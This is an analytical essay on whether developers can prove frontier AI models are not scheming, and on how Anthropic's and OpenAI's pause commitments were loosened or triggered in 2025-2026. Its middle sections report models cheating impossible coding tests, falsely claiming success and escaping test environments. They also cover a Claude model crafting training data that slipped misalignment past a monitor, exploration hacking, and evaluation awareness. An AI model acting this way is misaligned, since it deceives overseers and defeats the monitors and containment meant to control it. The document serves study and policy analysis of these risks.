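Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all point away from scheming. He said that even then he might put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is not.

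The calculation is easiest in odds. A 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.0309, and the 0.25% limit is odds of about 0.0025. New evidence divides the odds by its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 13 reduces the odds to 0.0024, just under the limit, while a ratio of 12 leaves them just over. The table shows how much risk remains after evidence of different strengths, starting from 3% and from a less favourable 20%.

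| Further evidence of safety | Risk left, starting from 20% | Risk left, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% |
| 4:1 | 5.9% | 0.77% |
| 10:1 | 2.4% | 0.31% |
| 13:1 | 1.9% | 0.24% |
| 100:1 | 0.25% | 0.03% |

A company could try to achieve the remaining reduction in risk by monitoring or restricting the model instead of aligning it, but Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction this way would be impossible or too burdensome.

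The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, and nobody has a record of past schemers from which to estimate it. If two reviewers accept the same 16:1 evidence, one who starts at 50% ends at 5.9%, and one who starts at 5% ends at 0.33%. Under a limit of 1%, they would reach opposite decisions. Greenblatt thought that other well-regarded researchers might be two to four times more optimistic than he was. That would lower his 3% to between 0.75% and 1.5%, which is still too high.

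Greenblatt also pointed out that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to reach than high confidence in safety in 80% of cases. Suppose 100 companies each have a finished model, and all the models pass every available test, but eighty are honest and twenty are scheming. To a reviewer, each model has an 80% chance of being safe, but the reviewer cannot tell which twenty to refuse. The only way to be sure of stopping all twenty is to refuse the eighty honest models too.

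With a test that every honest model passes and a schemer passes only one time in a hundred, the reviewer can approve about eighty models from the same mix, each with a risk of about 0.25%. A worst-case requirement calls for this kind of evidence, so a developer may be right that its model is probably fine and still have no case to submit.

### What behaviour can show

Behavioural tests could provide such evidence if models acted the same way whether or not they thought they were being tested. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. Even if an invariant model recognised every test, the results would still apply to real use. Anthropic encourages the property in the document that describes how its models should behave, but this doesn't establish that the models have it.

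AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model was deceiving anyone. If it were suspicious equally often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it distinguish that work from an evaluation, and a scheming model that held back whenever it was suspicious would hold back 96% of the time. But at a million tasks a day, the other 4% would still give it 40,000 chances a day to misbehave. A reviewer would need to know how often the model suspects an evaluation in real use and how it behaves when it does not.

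A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also cause harm directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A worst-case reviewer would therefore give a failed test much more weight than a passed one.

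Testers have tried to find out why a model behaves well by reading its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI study that drew on interviews with 25 experts, describes this text as the most informative signal monitors now have and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Some of this deterioration had happened by December. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

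Even a perfect test covers only the version of the model tested. Two networks with different weights can give the same answers to every question and still behave differently after identical further training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cites a conference paper by Bakman and colleagues whose title states that black-box evaluation, which looks only at outputs, "cannot guarantee post-update alignment". Companies update their models often, so a certificate based on behaviour might be out of date after the next round of training.

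A developer could instead seek assurance by screening the training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how far such screening can be trusted. They asked a Claude model to write training data that would look harmless to a monitor resembling Anthropic's production monitors but would leave a small research model misaligned, and they let Claude practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

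The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic uses data screening as one of several defences. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary data makes a model misaligned. It is much stronger evidence about the worst case, because an AI system that writes training data for its successors might have the same advantage. Earlier work had already produced broad misalignment from data that looked harmless, including biographical facts that were innocuous individually. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a clean screening report what the model learned.

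Balcells Obeso and colleagues, including Hubinger, want to improve safety testing so that using more compute gives progressively more confidence. Data that got past the monitors could also help improve later ones. That would make tests harder to fool, but each new monitor would have to be tested again against an attacker at least as capable as the model under review.

### Looking inside the model

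If a model's outputs can mislead, researchers can examine the computation that produces them. The most ambitious interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer a neural network completely, much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. A complete account could show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, even one that would activate only on untested inputs. This would come closer to worst-case assurance than any amount of testing.

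Two leading teams have turned away from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability group described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, was now focusing on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text were making better progress, and Anthropic already used them in monitors, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

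Some of the reasons for the change are encouraging. Anthropic needs its interpretability researchers to investigate real misbehaviour, and they can increasingly help explain what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But a partial view that helps them find the cause of one incident is much less useful for a safety case, which has to establish that no such cause is present anywhere.

The research company Goodfire is more hopeful about full understanding. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's claim that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's error measure by only 2.9%, most neurons appeared to have a single role, and automatically written explanations predicted when neurons would fire. testingthewaters praises the work but notes that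 nobody knows whether it applies to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

Average error is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because a mechanism that operates once in a million prompts would hardly change it. Researchers could remove such a mechanism, or fail to explain it, and still report a figure close to 2.9%. Goodfire's results make a complete account seem more achievable, but they do not show what the unexplained part contains.

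A method that cannot explain everything might still be good at finding hidden goals, and researchers can measure how good by planting such goals in models. If investigators found the planted goal in all 50 models they examined, the 3/*n* rule would support a miss rate below about 6%. If a new model began with a 20% chance of scheming and the method never raised false alarms, a clean result would then reduce that chance to about 1.5%. Reaching 0.25% would take about 300 models with planted goals and no misses. The dozens of models that satisfied Tarn's reviewer would not have satisfied Greenblatt.

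The larger uncertainty is whether the hidden goals researchers plant in a model resemble those that develop on their own. Researchers know what they planted, and the model may store a planted goal in a simpler form than one that developed over months of training. Greenblatt expected this difficulty to limit confidence in any new technique for reading models, however well it did in trials. Taylor and colleagues reported in May 2026 that simple tools for reading models were entering production use, but that more advanced ones were not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical work.

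### Training models by debate

Instead of examining a finished model, as the approaches so far do, developers could train a model in a way that gives a reason to expect it to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results.

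In the version they had in mind, one copy of the model, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and a second copy, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate narrows to one disputed claim, then to one part of that claim, until the question is small enough for a person to judge. A person who could not check a two-week research project might still check whether one line of it follows from the line before. Training rewards the copies based on the person's judgment, and if the rules are right, neither copy can gain by lying.

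The safety case then needs four claims. The first is that training has brought both copies close to their best possible play. The second is that, at that level of play, the system gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, ε. The fourth is that an error rate of ε cannot cause anything unacceptable where the company uses the system.

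The argument falls short of worst-case assurance because of its last claim. Let ρ be the most damage that a single decision can do and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with everything at risk. If a bad decision wastes an hour of research and the system makes 500 decisions between corrections, the worst outcome is 500 wasted hours. If one decision could let the model escape, ρ is enormous, so a low error rate provides little assurance.

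Buhl and colleagues therefore describe a narrow setting. One copy of the AI answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues also discuss ways to extend the argument to high-stakes uses, but those ideas are less developed.

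In theory, two debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect play could lead a judge with modest resources to the right answer on a very large class of problems, many of them far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Real models have limits, so a debater may make an obfuscated argument, a false case whose flaw neither side can find in any practical amount of time. The prover and estimator roles are meant to make this a losing strategy, provided that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the result. In experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but experimenters have not found the same benefit when that advantage was small or absent.

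A scheming model might also avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rely on debate, Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that the model was not passing up large rewards. They thought this would be easier to detect than scheming, which is hard even to define, but they did not know how to get the evidence and strongly expected to need new interpretability methods for looking inside models.

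They did not think anyone could make a strong alignment argument from their sketch in 2025. Three of them later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It warns that existing debate methods may not work for judging alignment research because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

### Proof and its limits

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", including Bengio, want formal proof to provide assurance that testing cannot. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification, with certainty or with a stated probability. If all three were sound, the reviewer would not have to know whether the system was scheming, because a scheming system could not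 produce a valid proof for a harmful plan.

Critics mostly doubt the first two parts. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, so it is only as good as the match between that model and the real world. Engineers can write down how a valve affects the pressure in a tank, but nobody can write down how an email will affect a minister or how an unfamiliar molecule will behave in every human body. The specification is just as hard for a general system, because nobody has the exact definition of catastrophe that a proof about Tarn 5 would have needed. Supporters can start with narrow tasks where good models exist, but a company near the assurance threshold wants a licence for a system that can do almost anything.

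Proofs are becoming easier to write. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists work under a heading about language models making formal software verification feasible "at a much larger scale". Easier proof-writing would be valuable for ordinary software, such as the program that keeps an experiment off the internet, but researchers would still have to work out what to prove about the model itself.

People sometimes go further and say that computer science has already shown such proof to be impossible, based on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever print the word "harm". Someone could then take any program, silence its output, and add an instruction to print "harm" when it finishes. Running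 the checker on the modified program would show whether the original ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

The theorem is about all programs at once, and it is compatible with proofs about particular ones. Programmers have written certain compilers and operating-system kernels with proof in mind, and have proved that they meet their specifications. A checker can also be completely reliable whenever it approves a program, as long as it can reject safe programs that it cannot verify, which is how "stop unless shown safe" already works.

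The theorem does not cover a single run of a neural network, because the number of possible inputs is finite, but there are still far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and prompts 1,000 fragments long, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Faster methods exist for small networks and simple properties, but the general problem is NP-hard for common types of network, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast in every case.

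These limits rule out a universal test that a reviewer could apply to any system a company trains. They do not rule out designing a system to be checkable from the start and supplying the proof with it. This approach would also address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases mostly concern finished systems. Today's frontier models were not built to be checked, and nobody has shown that a checkable system could match their capabilities. If it could not, a developer might have to give up much of the capability it wanted in order to meet the requirement.

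### Alignment research done by AI

Optimists expect AI systems to do much of the missing research, and some good results support this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a single fault to reduce, such as deception or flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, measured the result and tried again.

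The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults in the study. The improvements held on a benchmark the automated researchers had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with safety research experience had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse than the automated researchers. The automated researchers did no better when they started from the people's ideas.

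Each of those faults already had a test that could score the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. They also note that leading companies' own researchers might have had better ideas with more time. The study is strong evidence that AI can speed up work on faults that people know how to measure, but worst-case assurance is mostly needed for faults that people do not know how to measure.

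Bowkis and colleagues explain why the difference matters. In the usual plan, researchers confirm that one generation of AI agents is not scheming, use those agents to help assess the next generation, and repeat. Each assessment depends on judgements that nobody can score, such as how much a result from a small test model reveals about a much more capable one. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and agents trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people do not notice. This could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous system, even if no agent intended to mislead anyone.

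Some of the errors are already visible. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Other errors might be harder for a human reviewer to anticipate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under examination can learn that it is being tested for scheming.

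They also worry about how researchers add up evidence. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if the arguments share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three fail if it is, that chance rises to about 5%. Adding more arguments built on the same assumption would not bring it below 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share many assumptions, including some that no person has noticed.

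In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, until better experiments showed that they were wrong. Alignment researchers may not find their mistakes in time, because releasing the model could be what reveals that a safety case was overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can check and predict how well their skill carries over to tasks that people cannot, or they could find better ways to supervise the uncheckable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress so far, despite considerable effort.

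If the agents are scheming, the problem is worse, because they may hide their errors on purpose. Greenblatt roughly estimated how much progress AI help might add before expert-beating AI arrives. He optimistically assumed one year with systems that tripled the pace of research and another with systems that multiplied it by ten, then halved the benefit to account for delays and difficulties. This came to about six extra years of progress, five of which depended on the faster systems. A company would need a strong safety case for those systems before it could trust their work on safety, and he doubted they would be even four times less likely to scheme than the expert-beating AI.

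Greenblatt was much more hopeful about what would follow if a company could make a convincing case for AI that outperforms experts, because such AI could replace nearly all the people doing intellectual work. Westover thinks no convincing case is possible today. Lifland judged that the research would take many years, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI in it. Greenblatt considered a case for a 5% risk limit more viable than one for 0.25%, though still difficult on the same schedule.

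Greenblatt's figure of under 20% applies to companies racing to build AI that outperforms experts by the end of 2028. A halt would remove that deadline, so the figure doesn't predict how long a halt would last. Researchers could then spend ten years on interpretability or on checkable systems, and AI systems below the threshold could keep helping them. How much those systems could help would depend on the threshold. If it allowed the systems that make research ten times faster, the halt might be years shorter, but the reviewer would first have to decide whether to trust those systems.

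## What developers did when the condition came close to binding

A company that sets its own condition for stopping can avoid a halt by meeting the condition or by changing it, and Anthropic did both. Between September 2023 and February 2026, it had a public commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It met the condition at one level of capability and removed the commitment before reaching the next. OpenAI had a comparable clause. In August 2026, days after a model came close to triggering that clause, OpenAI started rewriting the document that contained it.

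### What Anthropic committed to in 2023

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level had its own rules for protecting a model's weights from theft and for deploying the model. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own.

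Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to safeguard them. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise covered more than Karnofsky's partial pause.

The company planned to test for the next level every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model just below that trigger point could then grow fourfold before the next test and still have only about two-thirds of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

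If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once it had put the safeguards in place, or once it had found that the test was too cautious, written a better one and updated the policy. A company could use the second route honestly, but the people who wanted to restart would also judge whether the test had been too cautious.

ASL-3 mainly required security against criminals and other non-state thieves, and a thorough attempt by experts to get catastrophic help out of the model. It did not require worst-case assurance, which was left to ASL-4. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said ASL-4 might need assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Hubinger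 wanted policies to state this kind of gap openly, and Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety work falls behind.

The 2023 text allowed few exceptions. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it, but only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees now elect most of the board.

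### How the exception grew

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from October 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The same version contained a much wider exception than the policy had before. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new exceptions.

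Ordinary competition could trigger the 2024 exception, which required only a rival that was nearly as advanced and less careful. The 2023 exception had required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy after small lapses in following them. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic then changed the rules to fit its practice, extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin. It had sensible reasons for both changes, since the short interval had led to rushed tests and nobody could predict the margin reliably.

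In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it activated its ASL-3 protections, while the ASL-4 standards were still largely undefined.

The activation was the policy's clearest success. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of the new model helping someone build a biological weapon was low, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. It tightened its security and added classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for biological weapons without something like the RSP, but he is less sure that the effort was worth the other work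 it displaced.

That month Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, arguing that models at this level did not justify protection against them. The change was small, but it made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

The ASL-3 conditions were demanding but achievable. Experts can attack a classifier for weeks to see whether it fails, and engineers can restrict how fast data leaves a building, all without knowing whether the model is honest.

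### The end of the commitment

By early 2026, the policy contained a threshold more like the one in a worst-case requirement. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped both the promise of an affirmative case and the commitment to pause.

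The timing does not show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid writing the case. Karnofsky says that he had wanted the change much sooner and that no new finding about the risk from current models prompted it. But Anthropic resolved its doubt differently in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, it could not rule out a biological risk, so it applied safeguards it had already built. In 2026, it found it hard to rule out that the model had reached the research threshold, but relied on its judgement that the model had not. The doubt may have been weaker in 2026, and only Anthropic was in a position to say.

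Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to its ambiguous thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people in a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

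Anthropic's other main reason was that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels. It cited the research institute RAND, which says that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The company saw that its condition would probably cause a long halt, so it removed the condition before that could happen. It defended the removal with the collective action argument that Karnofsky also used.

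### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make the "strong argument" against catastrophe at the top threshold. It will promote this recommendation but does not promise to follow it unless others do.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. It describes these as public goals, not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must make that argument explicitly in the report. If the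 argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above its top threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good.

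Neither is likely to cause a halt soon. The first requires a clear lead, which Amodei says is rare among American companies, and would lapse as soon as a rival caught up. The second applies only if a competitor can make the argument, and none can while no method for making it exists. Anthropic has not promised to wait if several developers are close together and none can show that its models are safe.

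In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires a pause.

### Whether honesty was worth the loss

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to approve of it cautiously. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt the reaction would be the same if Anthropic admitted to high risk in a Risk Report while defending the release. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

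On the other side, they compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the commitment, paused when required and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and that no other frontier developer explains its decisions about internal models in as structured a way.

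They had never thought a pause likely, so to them the company was giving up little. They were probably right that a pause was unlikely, but the rewrite also changed the default when safety is in doubt. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and had to invoke an exception to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If a rival were careless, Anthropic might end up with the same safeguards under either policy, but under the old one it would have had to announce that it was making an exception.

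Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning, that competition prevents one company from stopping, means it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. They also think it could have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level. Anthropic currently sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it guarantees outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances.

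### The dispute over what had been promised

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in response to the rewrite that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not give in later. None of them had said that the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Habryka argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

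Hubinger answered that the old policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause. He agreed that Anthropic could always change the text, but said that was a separate complaint. He added that he had expected RSPs to work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

Karnofsky said a voluntary pause had never been one of his core goals for these policies and that his early writing on them had discussed escape clauses. He wished the first RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Some critics said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also said he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

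The 2023 text supports Habryka's view of what a reader could reasonably have believed. The exception covered only extreme emergencies, and Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Karnofsky has a stronger case for the period after October 2024, when the wider clause had made the promise conditional. However, that clause was in a footnote, and many people evidently missed it.

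Hubinger's distinction is correct but offers little help to anyone who relied on the promise. Parliament might repeal a law, but people can still rely on it because the company it binds has no vote in parliament. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the RSP, decided whether it applied and could repeal it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" clause

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Under the April 2025 version, the company was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls for that level. The clause covered development as well as release. But OpenAI would decide what was adequate, and the halt would end once it had specified those measures.

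The clause came close to applying in early August 2026, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company paused some of the work on Astra and slowed the rest. It tightened restrictions on testing the model (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). By 18 August it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

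A sceptic could cite this as a clear example of a company changing a rule just as it was about to bind. More charitably, the clause required OpenAI to stop until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, and specifying them meant adding to the framework, so the rewrite may have been the intended way to meet the condition. On either reading the clause was weak, because OpenAI could satisfy it with a document, without evidence that the safeguards worked.

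On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring when staff use the model, and further protections on release. By then, a later version of Astra was among the strongest models available to the public. Whatever the clause required in August, it kept the Astra line off the market for no more than about three months.

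Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has been less categorical. Early versions listed a hold on development as one possible response if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. The September 2025 version relies on reviews of safety cases before release and before some large internal deployments. These reviews can block deployment without stopping the company from training the model.

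### The stops of 2026

Companies halted some frontier work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Anthropic then postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

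| Stop | Scope | Stated cause | Length | Changes made during the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and some work on Astra | An escape from a test environment, and possible Critical cyber capability | About two weeks | Tighter security, more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Stronger containment, with training kept offline |
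| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Alignment and security below a new, higher standard | At least six weeks, to January | Still under way, with staff moved to alignment and related work |

The August stop was the most closely tied to a written condition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold as reasons for concern. OpenAI could no longer argue confidently that Astra was incapable of a certain kind of harm, which is a failed inability argument. But the halt was partial, and the capability in question was hacking. Nobody had asked OpenAI to show what Astra would do with that capability if it were deceiving its developers.

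OpenAI responded by making its research environments more secure, monitoring its models' written reasoning more widely and doing more alignment research. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing, a substantial amount that the company accepted without a regulator's order. The measures did not prevent another containment failure about a month later.

The September stop followed that failure and led OpenAI to endorse something close to the stricter default. On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of those in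 aviation or nuclear power. Training resumed three days later, so OpenAI did not treat a finished safety case of that quality as a condition for restarting.

OpenAI had improved its containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models look for ways out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI can also now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

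This is better evidence than a list of tests that found no problems, because the testers were trying to break the safeguards. In a safety case, it would support a control argument. A worst-case reviewer would still ask whether the models reported every exit they found. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide one, and human testers might not be good enough to notice the omission. Containment during training also does not show what a model will do once staff give it access to the company's code.

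Anthropic's delay is the closest case to a halt caused by a lack of assurance. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that the company put off pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. He says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

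The six-week delay was a significant setback for a company in a close race. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up half of it. No rule required Anthropic to delay, and it did so nine months after dropping its commitment. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the company had not decided to go ahead regardless of risk. It also suggests that something other than a written promise can make a company stop.

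However, in this passage Amodei names a month for restarting but no test that the next model's safeguards must pass. If Anthropic restarts in January, outsiders will be unable to tell whether it has met its higher standard or only waited until the planned date. The words "at least" leave room for an extension. Extending the delay because its alignment work had fallen short would be much stronger evidence that a self-imposed standard can hold.

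None of these stops ended because a developer had met an alignment requirement that somebody else could check. OpenAI restarted in October once it was satisfied with its own containment, and Anthropic's delay is not over. All three began with problems that the companies had some idea how to work on. Engineers can disconnect a training cluster from the internet in days and improve the security around a model's weights in weeks. Worst-case assurance may take many years, and no company has yet stopped without knowing roughly when it could start again. The best evidence of what a company would do if it faced such an open-ended stop is still Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw the promise that it expected to cause one.

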